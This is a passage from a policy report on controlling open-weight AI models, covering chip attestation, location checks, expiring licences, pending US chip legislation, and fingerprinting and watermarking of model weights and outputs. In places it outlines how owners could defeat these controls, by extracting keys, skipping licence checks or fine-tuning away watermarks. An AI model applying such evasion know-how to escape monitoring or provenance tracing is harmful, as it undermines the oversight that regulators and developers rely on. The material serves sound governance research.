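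Compute limits are therefore more useful against harms that require running a model at large scale. A person who wants help with one weapon needs only one conversation, and a fraudster with a workstation could deceive 40 victims at a time. A government that wanted to read and answer the messages of a whole population would need data centres. A state that stole a leading model would also need data centres to use it throughout its economy or army, so chip controls limit what a thief gains even after the weights are stolen.

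A criminal group could talk to 1,000 victims at once by buying 25 of these workstations, with about $340,000 worth of gaming cards. It could spread the purchases over many shops and the electricity use over several buildings. Above that scale, it soon becomes more practical to buy or rent data-centre chips from a supplier, who can ask questions.

### Which controls on inference are feasible

Ansari used the published documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service to assess twenty measures that regulators could apply when a model runs. Fifteen of them already have a working commercial basis. The readiness ratings in the table are Ansari's, and the last two columns apply some of the measures to open-weight models.

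| Measure | Readiness | Open-weight model on a rented server | Local offline model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity and request records | In use | The cloud company knows the renter, but not the prompts | None |
| Limits on use per customer | In use | A limit on chips or hours | None |
| Filters on outputs | In use | Only if the renter keeps them | Only if the user keeps them |
| Off-switch | In use | The cloud company can stop the machine | None |
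| Proof from a sealed part of the chip of what ran | 2 to 3 years | Possible on suitable chips | Only with the owner's help |
| Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer | 5 to 10 years | Only if the renter runs the proof software | Only if the user runs it |
| Energy record for each request | Speculative | None yet | None |

A measure counts as "in use" if at least one large provider sells a product with the necessary technology, even if the measure wouldn't stop someone who tried to defeat it. Ansari rated the measures against opponents with three levels of skill in four roles: the developer, the company that runs the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it. Output filters were adequate in only two of the twelve combinations, partly adequate in five and inadequate in five. Cryptographic signatures on an agent's use of tools did best, with five adequate ratings and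 no inadequate ones. No measure was adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the measures, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The broad division between measures that exist and measures that need research is therefore probably sound.

The most practical measures for open weights act on the account or the machine. A cloud company can check who rents a server, limit how many chips one customer gets and switch the server off under a court order, without knowing which model is running. Ansari finds that these platform controls can survive fine-tuning, unlike controls inside the model. A user who owns the hardware has no such platform, so any limit on that user would have to be built into the chip.

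## Chips that verify or limit their own use

Under several proposals, AI chips would have built-in controls that also apply to people who own their hardware. A chip could prove what software it is running, show roughly where it is, or stop when a permit expires. A model's weights could also be locked so that only these chips can open them. But owners could try to interfere with the controls, since they control the chip's power supply and network cable and can open its casing.

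| Control | Does it work offline? | What an owner could do in principle | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Partly: the chip can sign a report, but someone outside has to receive it | Extract the chip's key and forge reports, or send none | In products, though not built to resist a hostile owner |
| Location check | No | Unplug the chip, or use its key on a computer elsewhere | Prototypes, and some use inside companies |
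| Expiring licence | Yes | Make the chip skip the check | Papers, with some parts in products |
| Encrypted weights | Yes, once the chip has the key | Read the unlocked weights out of the chip | Products for single chips, research prototypes |

### Attestation

An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about what it is running. It takes four steps.

1. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but not to forge them.
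2. When the chip starts, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its basic software. It then calculates a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. An outside checker sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash.
4. The checker uses the public key to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report, and compares the hash with a list of approved software. The random number shows that the report is not an old recording.

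Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary keys, signed start-up software and reports, according to Ansari's April 2026 study of hardware controls. Nvidia built them for cloud customers who want proof that the server's owner can't read their data. They don't protect the chip against physical attack, and Ansari found that they did not yet work across several chips at once. Large models need many chips. Kimi K3, for example, needs about 20 H100s.

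An offline machine could store its signed reports for an inspector to collect. But a report proves only that a certain program ran on that chip. The owner may have run a different program on an older chip that doesn't produce such reports.

### Location checks

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A server in a known place can therefore send a chip a random number, time the signed reply and calculate the chip's maximum possible distance from the server.

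Greatest distance in kilometres = round-trip time in milliseconds × 300 ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little about where the chip is, since a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

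Relaying the signal can't make a distant chip look close, because the relay adds delay. An owner who extracted the key could install it in an ordinary computer near the server, but would have to do this for every chip. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for these checks, reports working prototypes on H100s. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

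An offline chip can't respond to a location check. The missing response is a useful warning only if the chip's owner has promised to keep it connected. A response shows where the chip is, but not what it is computing.

### Licences that expire

An operating licence is a file, signed by a regulator, that allows one chip to do a certain amount of computing, like credit on a prepaid electricity meter. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, then counts down as it works. For each renewal, the chip generates a new random number that the regulator has to include in the signed file, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The owner can carry the request out and the new licence back on a memory stick, so this control can limit a machine that is never connected to a network.

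Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. When the chip's usage credit runs out, the blocks cause faults that stop it from working. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

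A milder scheme from RAND would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its computing speed. This would ruin a training run but barely inconvenience one private user. To stop private use, a licence scheme would have to shut the chip down completely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion of its weights for each token, which takes roughly 10 billion operations. At 1% of 400 trillion useful operations a second, an H100 could still generate up to 400 tokens a second. Even if the scheme also cut memory speed to 1%, the chip could generate up to about 12 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

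Intel has sold a comparable system that unlocks extra processor features for customers who pay. Ansari rates off-switches for AI chips as still needing research. The switches would also have to withstand attacks by owners with physical access to the chip. A company that wants to avoid fees might tamper with the chip's software, a well-funded criminal group could buy equipment to disturb the chip's voltage while it checks the licence, and a state could edit the circuits with an ion beam.

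Ansari argues that protection need not be perfect, because even a state couldn't afford to edit thousands of chips one at a time. The argument is good when applied to data centres, but much weaker when applied to someone who wants a single copy of gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one chip.

### Weights that open only on approved chips

A developer could also encrypt a model's weights before handing them out. The customer's chip sends the developer an attestation report, and if the report is approved, the developer returns the decryption key in a form that only that chip can use. As in other confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area. The chip can then run the model offline, though the developer could make the key expire.

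Extracting the unlocked weights from one chip does far more damage than defeating a licence check, which frees only that chip, because the attacker can publish the unencrypted file for anyone to use. Every additional customer gives attackers another chip to try. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the sealed areas of Intel's older processors, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

Encryption can't restrict the use of weights that a developer has already published unencrypted. The developer can encrypt its next model, but anyone with a copy of the current one can still run it on any chip with enough memory.

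A government could instead require new chips to block certain models. If the chips used a list of hashes to identify those models, the owner could get past it by changing one weight, as on a hosting site. To prevent this, the chips would have to block all unapproved software, including a student's homemade model.

### FlexHEG

The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), combines several of these functions. It would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could count operations, check licences and sign claims about what the chip had done. Opening the enclosure would wipe its keys and could blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Governments or owners could update the rules without replacing the hardware.

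Since the second processor monitors all the work, it could also help show that a company did not carry out a secret training run. If the company's declared work accounts for all the operations its chips performed, none are left over for such a run. Private use of a finished model is much harder to rule out this way. If the records left 2% of one H100's operations in a day unexplained, that would be enough, counting arithmetic alone, for gpt-oss-120b to process tens of millions of tokens.

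FlexHEG is still a design. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security, and strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari found no published work on how much the second processor would slow the AI chip.

### How ready the controls are

Ansari's study rates twenty controls on computing hardware, a different set from the twenty inference measures that Ansari assessed elsewhere.

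| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Location checks by software, a chip registry, attestation with existing features |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, off-switches, FlexHEG, attestation that resists a hostile owner |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several parties sign |

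Everything in the first row works from outside the chip, and none of it can limit a home computer. Chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop controls inside the chip, and the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari published, the chips would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034.

The ratings come from published research, not hardware tests. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious one, so the ratings are unlikely to be too generous.

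### What Congress is considering

American lawmakers have concentrated on smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set up security mechanisms for advanced chips sold abroad, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*.

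The bill has become more flexible over time. An August 2025 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025) called for a mechanism that permits location checks. The March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets Commerce choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead. Commerce would have a year to impose the first mechanisms. It could add stronger ones later but wouldn't have to, and they might not arrive until four years after the bill became law. Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly objects that the audits should be unannounced, as some nuclear inspections are, so that buyers have no time to hide anything.

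The March version also requires a report to Commerce when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still where it should be. If Commerce chose location checks, an exported chip that went offline would therefore come to the department's attention.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but in December 2025 it announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country the chips are in. Tracking is therefore probably feasible for a cooperative data centre, but it is much less certain how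 well it would work against a determined smuggler.

Congress may soon decide whether businesses must track their chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The text came out on 8 December. It requires businesses to track their chips and tightens the rules on sales and rentals, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House could vote on it within days.

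These measures would not affect home users. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act excluded consumer hardware, did not require off-switches and left the option of slowing chips down for later study. The March version also applies only to exported chips. Foster plans to propose a stricter rule in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. In 2025 he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters.

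### Governed hardware instead of restricted weights

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes the broadest case for this kind of hardware. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models without offering an alternative drives people to smuggled chips, offshore providers and private machines, where officials see even less. Gomes says governments should instead let the weights spread and put the safeguards in the chips.

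There is little evidence that restrictions displace use in this way. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that some buyers get around the rules, but not how many others give up. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools, but these were public services, not downloaded models. Someone who already runs a model offline also can't become much less visible.

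The argument about access is stronger. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of them have regions with AI chips. Elsewhere, a government can download a small model and adapt it to local needs on ordinary servers. Those servers lack the proposed controls, so the people with the most to gain from open weights would mostly be outside the system. Gomes suggests subsidising governed chips for public health and education, which could bring in some public services but not private users.

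The hardest premise to defend is that chips can provide the missing safeguards. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether a model is writing a poem or planning a break-in. Attestation could identify the weights by their hash, but fine-tuning changes the hash, whether it teaches the model Swahili or removes its refusals. Requiring regulators to approve every altered copy would end the free adaptation that makes open weights valuable, while allowing unknown copies would let dangerous ones run too.

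Gomes proposes three initial rules. Large training runs would leave signed records. Governed chips would check in periodically, and any that failed to would lose some abilities but keep running. The most capable models would run only as attested copies that nobody could duplicate.

This last rule is hard to reconcile with open weights, which Gomes defines as weights that others can download, run and adapt without depending on a central provider. A model tied to approved machines doesn't meet that definition. The restriction could still be a good compromise, since a hospital could run a leading model on its own servers without sending patient data to the developer. But it works only if nobody ever publishes a copy of the model without this restriction.

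The technical support for the rule is also limited. Gomes relies on two research systems, TALOS and Keyfort, that prevent people from cloning a sealed program. In tests, Keyfort moved programs with up to 16 kilobytes of stored data, but the gpt-oss-120b file is about 4 million times that size. Most sealed areas also run on a computer's main processor, and graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast in tests that Gomes cites.

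For offline machines, Gomes proposes licences that the chip itself checks and that are renewed over a network or by hand delivery, along with stored logs and inspections where necessary. This is reasonable for a warship or a power station, because the government knows who runs it and can send an inspector. It doesn't help with a chip whose owner is unknown or one that predates the rules.

### The chips that already exist

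Gomes acknowledges that older chips will keep working for years, and compares the transition to phasing out leaded petrol. New products have to meet the standard, and old ones gradually matter less. Suppose every AI chip made from today had the controls, and the world's total computing capacity, now 100 units, doubled each year.

Ungoverned share after t years = 1 ÷ 2^t

| Years from now | Total capacity | Governed | Ungoverned | Ungoverned share |
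|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 3 | 800 | 700 | 100 | 12.5% |

The ungoverned share falls to one eighth in three years, but the ungoverned amount shrinks only as owners retire old chips. If 10% of those chips stopped working each year, 73% would remain after three years. The controls also aren't ready today. If they took 18 months to four years to develop, the ungoverned stock would grow at the same rate to between 2.8 and 16 times its present size before the first governed chip went on sale.

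As old chips without these controls become a smaller share of the world's computing capacity, a government can more easily limit the largest training runs, because a developer that needs a big part of the newest capacity would have to use governed chips. Better training methods weaken this limit. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, after three years the old chips could train a model that would take 216 times as many of them today.

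Controls built into new chips would not affect people who run finished models on hardware they already have. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips, excluding gaming cards, which is enough to run about a million copies of Kimi K3 at 20 chips each. Most of those chips belong to large companies that regulators know, but the companies can sell the ones they replace, which would put chips without controls in the hands of owners regulators don't know.

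The comparison with leaded petrol fails for the same reason. Petrol burns once, and the harm from its lead depends on how much people burn. An old server can run a model for years, and one copy of the model may be enough for a serious crime.

### Abuse, privacy and foreign chips

Whoever signs operating licences could disable the chips in a country's hospitals as well as those in its weapons laboratories. The US order of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline worldwide within hours. Officials could also disable chips that customers own by refusing to renew their licences, though this would take longer. A chip with a 90-day licence could keep running for up to 90 days after that decision, which would give a hospital time to go to court but also let a smuggler keep using the chip.

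FlexHEG's designers suggest that a group of governments could share this power. If every government had to approve each licence renewal, any one of them could shut the chips down by refusing. But if a chip kept its licence until every government agreed to revoke it, a single government could protect an ally that broke the rules.

Nvidia said in 2025 that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). This is a serious objection to off-switches, because hackers might learn to use them. It is a weaker objection to location checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that these checks need neither a backdoor nor an off-switch. The article suggests that Nvidia's underlying worry is that foreign customers will stop trusting its products.

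These measures also differ in how much private information they expose. A location check can reveal little more than the country a chip is in. A detailed log would show when a company trained its models and on how many chips, so FlexHEG's designers propose giving inspectors only a conclusion, such as confirmation that a training run stayed below a limit. Extending licences to home computers would create a register of everyone who owns a capable machine. Ansari warns that oppressive governments could misuse chip registries, and dissidents who run models locally to avoid leaving records would have good reason to fear such a register.

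Buyers who dislike the controls may also choose chips without them. Hardware rules depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and China is trying to end that dependence. Ansari's sources disagree about its progress, with one placing its chipmaking generations behind in important areas and another reporting Chinese chips close to recent Western designs. A game-theory study that Ansari cites found that very strict export controls can speed up a rival's chip development, and mandatory off-switches could plausibly do the same. Users of open-weight models could switch fairly easily, since llama.cpp already runs on Huawei's chips.

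## Recognising a model or its outputs after release

Controls built into new chips don't affect computers people already own. When investigators can't examine a computer, they have to work from what comes out of it, such as a copy of the weights, answers to prompts or a piece of text. The techniques below mostly help regulators work out which model is involved, and none can identify the person running it.

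| Technique | What the investigator needs | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint in the weights | Both sets of weights | One model descends from the other, or both from a common ancestor |
| Fingerprint in the answers | The original model, and a way to send prompts to the suspect one | The suspect model descends from the original |
| Watermark in the outputs | The text, and usually a secret key | The marked model wrote the text |

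### Fingerprints in the weights

A model's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them without erasing every trace of their starting values. Two models with different random starts therefore end up with unrelated weights, even if they are trained on the same data. A fine-tuned copy's weights still closely resemble the original model's.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units. Their order is arbitrary, because reshuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. So there is no reason for unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in an unrelated model, but it will resemble unit 5 in a fine-tuned copy. The test has four steps.

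1. For each layer, compare the weights of every unit in one model with those of every unit in the other.
2. Pair off the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Use a rank correlation to measure how closely the pairs follow the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1 and so on.
4. Combine the layers into a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated.

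The researchers tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, the Mistral model that leaked in January 2024, derives from Llama 2.

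Someone can defeat this version by reshuffling the units after copying a model, so Zhu and colleagues built a more robust test that runs sample text through both models and compares what the units produce. Reshuffling moves both of a unit's signals together, so the test matches units between the models once by each signal and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still detected a copy after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact p-value. Either test can show that two models share an origin, but not which came first or whether anyone broke a licence.

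### Family trees of derived models

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face holds nearly 3 million models, and that more than 60% of them come with no statement of what they were made from. Their tool infers which base model a model came from by reading a small sample of its file. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes, which takes two minutes, and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. The tool samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, so it can compare the values directly.

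In a test on 15 models with documented origins and 8 possible parents, the tool found all 13 true parents and made no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. It also recognises quantised copies. A 4-bit version of a Mistral model had a similarity of 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. A hosting site that had to remove a banned model could use a tool like this to find altered copies, whose hashes no longer match the original's.

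Many uploaders merge models by blending the weights of two or more into one. If a weight is 0.20 in one parent, 0.40 in the other and 0.25 in the merged model, the blend is 75% of the first parent and 25% of the second. The tool solves the same problem over about half a million positions at once, and in one case it recovered the proportions to within 0.011 of the published recipe.

A false match can damage a reputation. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying. The figure looks damning only when compared with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and people argued over it for days before anyone showed that comparison. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. It raised no false alarms in 107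 comparisons, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean many wrong accusations on a site with millions of models.

Heavy changes to a model can also hide its relationship to the original. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several fingerprints on versions of Llama-2-7b that developers had pruned by cutting out whole parts to make the model smaller. The direct similarity between the weights almost vanished. REEF, which compares the models' internal activity instead, did better, but its results varied a lot between versions.

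These tests can't detect distillation, because the student model starts from its own random weights and only learns to imitate the teacher's answers. Zhu and colleagues count a teacher and its distilled student as independent models. Comparing weights therefore couldn't show whether Moonshot distilled Claude, even if Anthropic gave an auditor Claude's closed weights.

### Fingerprints in the answers

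An investigator who suspects that a chatbot runs on a particular model usually can't see the chatbot's weights but can ask it questions. Comparing the answers directly is unreliable because unrelated models often answer alike. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how the answers change when the prompt contains typing errors.

The researchers send both models four programming prompts and four misspelled versions of each, and collect ten answers to every prompt, or 200 per model. Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers average the ten lists for each prompt, then subtract the average for the correctly spelled prompt from the average for each of its misspelled versions. This gives 16 changes per model, which they scale to the same length.

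Score = average over the 16 changes of (change in A − A's mean change) · (change in B − B's mean change)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The score is high if the same typing errors push both models' answers in the same direction. Subtracting the mean removes the part of a model's response that is common to all typing errors.

On a test set of 13 original models and 149 candidates, SetPrint detected 40% of the derived models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), the best earlier method that needs only a model's answers and no training, detected 37%. REEF, which needs access to the model's internals, detected 63%. A high SetPrint score is useful evidence that a model is derived from another, but a low score is only weak evidence that it isn't, because SetPrint missed 60% of the derived models.

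A developer can make a model easier to recognise by planting a fingerprint before release. The developer trains the model to give a particular reply to a secret question, then puts that question to suspect chatbots. However, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that nobody had systematically tested these fingerprints against a host that wants to hide a model's origin. Such a host can, for example, filter out questions that look strange.

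### Evidence from the order of training

Models memorise text from late in training a little better than text from early in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to trace a model without planting a marker in it. The original developer takes a sample of its training texts, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculates the rank correlation between those probabilities and the order in which it trained its own model on the texts. Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so an unrelated model should show no correlation beyond chance.

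The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases the p-value was at most 1 in 100 million. The correlations were tiny, so the test needs a lot of text, from 100,000 tokens for Pythia to 5 million for OLMo. The test also showed that one Pythia model was almost certainly trained on a different dataset from the one named in its documentation. Only someone who knows the training order can run the test, and most developers keep their training data private.

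The same idea can work on text alone, without access to the suspect model, but it is much weaker. One version counts how often runs of eight tokens in the text also appear in each batch of training data. With 640,000 tokens from a Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3, which is too high to count as evidence. It took 6.4 million tokens to reach 0.002, equivalent to 128,000 social media posts of 50 tokens each. Kuditipudi and colleagues accept that this method can't trace short posts to a model, though it might help estimate how much of a platform's text comes from a given model.

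Their other version needs far less text but much more computing. The developer repeats the last part of training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the suspect text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014, although a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher. In experiments on very small models, the test lost its power once someone fine-tuned the original on as little as 1% of the amount of data used to train it.

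### How a watermark works

A watermark makes text much easier to trace because the developer deliberately adds a pattern to it. To generate each token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary and then picks one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. In a common watermarking scheme, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to select part of the vocabulary, such as a quarter, and slightly raises the scores of those tokens. The selection changes with every token, so readers don't notice the pattern. Someone with the key can work out which tokens the software favoured at each point and count how many appear in the text.

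z = (favoured tokens found − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the software favours. If γ is a quarter, an unmarked 200-token text would contain about 50 favoured tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the detector finds 80, z is 4.9, and about two in a million unmarked texts would reach that count. A detector that flagged texts with 65 or more favoured tokens would flag about 1% of unmarked texts.

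The investigator can check the text using only the key, without running the model. A clear match is strong evidence that the text came from software using that key. Rewording the text weakens the pattern, and someone who works out the pattern may be able to imitate it in text the model didn't write.

This scheme suits hosted models. The model produces ordinary scores, and the surrounding software then adds the bonus. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) that anyone who runs an open-weight model also controls that software and can pick tokens from the ordinary scores instead. To mark the output of a local model, the developer has to put the preference for certain tokens into the weights.

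### Putting the watermark into the weights

One way is to train a copy of the model to imitate the scores with the bonus included, until it favours the right tokens without the bonus being added. Another is to add a small, secret pattern of random noise to some of the weights. Gloaguen and colleagues tested both on Llama-2-7B. After each kind of change to the model, they generated 100 texts of 200 tokens and measured how many the detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

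| Change to the marked model | Trained-in mark detected | Noise mark detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 98% | 97% |
| Half the weights set to zero | 100% | 97% |
| Merged half and half with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Each test used only 100 texts, so the middling figures could be off by about 10 points, but the pattern is clear. Quantisation does little harm to the watermark because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning and merging change that behaviour and destroy the watermark in the process. Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to remove a watermark, so many would do it by accident.

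Training the mark into a model for longer makes it somewhat easier to detect after fine-tuning. On a much smaller model, increasing this training from 40 million to 9 billion tokens raised detection after the same web-text fine-tuning from 47% to 63%, this time at a 1% false-alarm rate. Training a leading model for this long would be expensive.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) got better results in *OpenStamp* by changing only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into token scores. The meaning of the text so far determines which tokens the changed layer favours, so a reworded passage tends to keep part of the pattern. They tested it on sets of 500 texts of 200 tokens each, with a 1% false alarm rate. The detector caught every text from a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B, and 91% of texts that another model had reworded. On Mistral-7B, it caught 79% of reworded texts.

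After the marked Llama model was fine-tuned to follow instructions, its watermark could still be detected in every news-style text but in only 70% of its replies to instructions. That is a serious weakness, because most people use a model by giving it instructions. Deliberate fine-tuning on web text also weakened the watermark, though more slowly than it weakened older ones.

OpenStamp's detector compares each token's probability under the marked model with its probability under the unmarked original, then averages the logarithm of that ratio over the text, rather than using a simple count. The developer therefore has to keep the original last layer secret, which rules out models whose unmarked weights are already public. The typical score for unmarked text also depends on who or what wrote it, so a given score has no single p-value across all texts. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms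 on news articles could give more on poetry or on another model's writing.

Watermarks trained into a model need a separate defence against merging. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026). At every step of training in the mark, the researchers blended the model with its unmarked original and trained it so that the blend would also carry the mark. In tests with 500 prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, at a 1% false-alarm rate, detection after one common kind of merging exceeded that of an ordinary trained-in mark by an average of 25 percentage points and by as much as 51.

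The method remains vulnerable to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone cut the detection rate from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the new training data, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. Merging several marked and fine-tuned models then recovered part of the loss.

Unlike a fingerprint in the weights, a watermark can sometimes survive distillation. Gloaguen and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model fine-tuned on watermarked text learned to produce the watermark itself. A company that watermarks its hosted model's answers might therefore find the watermark in the output of a rival's model trained on them. None of these experiments tested this in a real distillation campaign, and a rival could weaken the watermark by rewording the answers or by training further on other text.

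### How often a hit is right

As with software that monitors every computer, how far to trust a detector's match also depends on how rare the thing it looks for is. If 1 document in 1,000 comes from the model, and a detector catches 95% of those documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 9% of the documents it flags will come from the model.

| Out of 100,000 documents | Number | Flagged |
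|---|---|---|
| From the model | 100 | 95 |
| From anyone else | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 hits (8.7%) are correct, so an investigator who treated every hit as proof would usually be wrong.

Cutting false alarms helps more than catching the last few marked texts. OpenStamp detected nearly all marked texts from unmodified models even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but about half the texts flagged at that rate would be unmarked. If a detector still caught 95% of marked texts at a rate of 0.01%, about nine in ten flagged texts would be marked, but it would normally need longer texts. A weakened watermark is close to useless for searching. After Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a trained-in watermark on web text, detection was 22% with 5% false alarms, so about 1 in 230 flagged texts would be marked.

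Detectors like this one are much more useful for checking a document that other evidence already links to a model than for scanning the internet. If police have seized a laptop and there is an even chance that a document came from the model on it, a hit from the 95% detector would be right 99% of the time.

### A different mark for each recipient

A developer that shares weights with a few partners can give each one a slightly different copy. Five yes-or-no differences are enough to tell 32 copies apart, although a real scheme would repeat them many times so that some survive changes to the file. If the weights appear online, the developer checks which differences they contain and looks up who received that copy. False alarms are also much less of a problem with a few dozen possible sources than in a search through millions of documents.

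The mark identifies which partner's copy leaked, but not who was responsible. The partner may have leaked it deliberately, employed someone who did, or been hacked. Partners who compare their copies could also find the differences and try to remove them. Even so, each partner has a good reason to guard its file, because a leak could be traced to its copy. An ordinary contract gives partners less reason to do so if nobody can tell where a leak came from.

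A watermark in a publicly released model can't identify individual users, because everyone downloads the same file. Gloaguen and colleagues note that watermarks carrying a longer message, such as a user's identity, don't apply when a developer releases a single fixed model. A site could in theory make a separately marked version for every account, but people pass files on, so the mark would often lead to the first downloader rather than the person who misused the model.

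### Watching public copies

The November 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that developers cannot fully prevent people from removing watermarks or disguising a model's ancestry. It still recommends both watermarking and ancestry tracing because they make anonymous misuse harder and can help assign responsibility after an incident. It describes monitoring after release as underdeveloped and suggests relying on indirect signals, including the altered versions of a model that people publish.

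Much of this is practical with existing tools. A developer could check new uploads for descendants of its model, test whether the popular ones still refuse dangerous requests, and track their download counts. At two minutes each, checking all of Hugging Face's nearly 3 million models would take about 11 years over one connection, or about a month over 130. Larger models would take longer, but checking only new uploads would take much less time.

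This would show, for example, that a version with its refusals removed had suddenly become popular, or that someone had combined the model with another trained on virology. It could also reveal uploaders who had dropped the original licence's limits on use, which, according to the framework, often fail to carry over to derived models. Since developers can't control other people's uploads, the framework relies on hosting platforms to control access and monitor use.

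The framework also recommends shared early warnings and a joint response to incidents. If one cloud company finds criminals using an altered model, it could send the model's fingerprint to other hosts, which could then search for closely related models under different names. These searches would not find a version that someone fine-tunes at home and never uploads.

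## Reducing harm when weights cannot be recalled

Once a capable open-weight model is on thousands of private disks, nobody can recall those copies or change them remotely, and few outsiders can tell when someone uses one. Developers can still make their next models less dangerous before publishing them. The only way to reduce harm from the existing copies is for governments and companies to make harm harder to carry out, whichever model a person uses.

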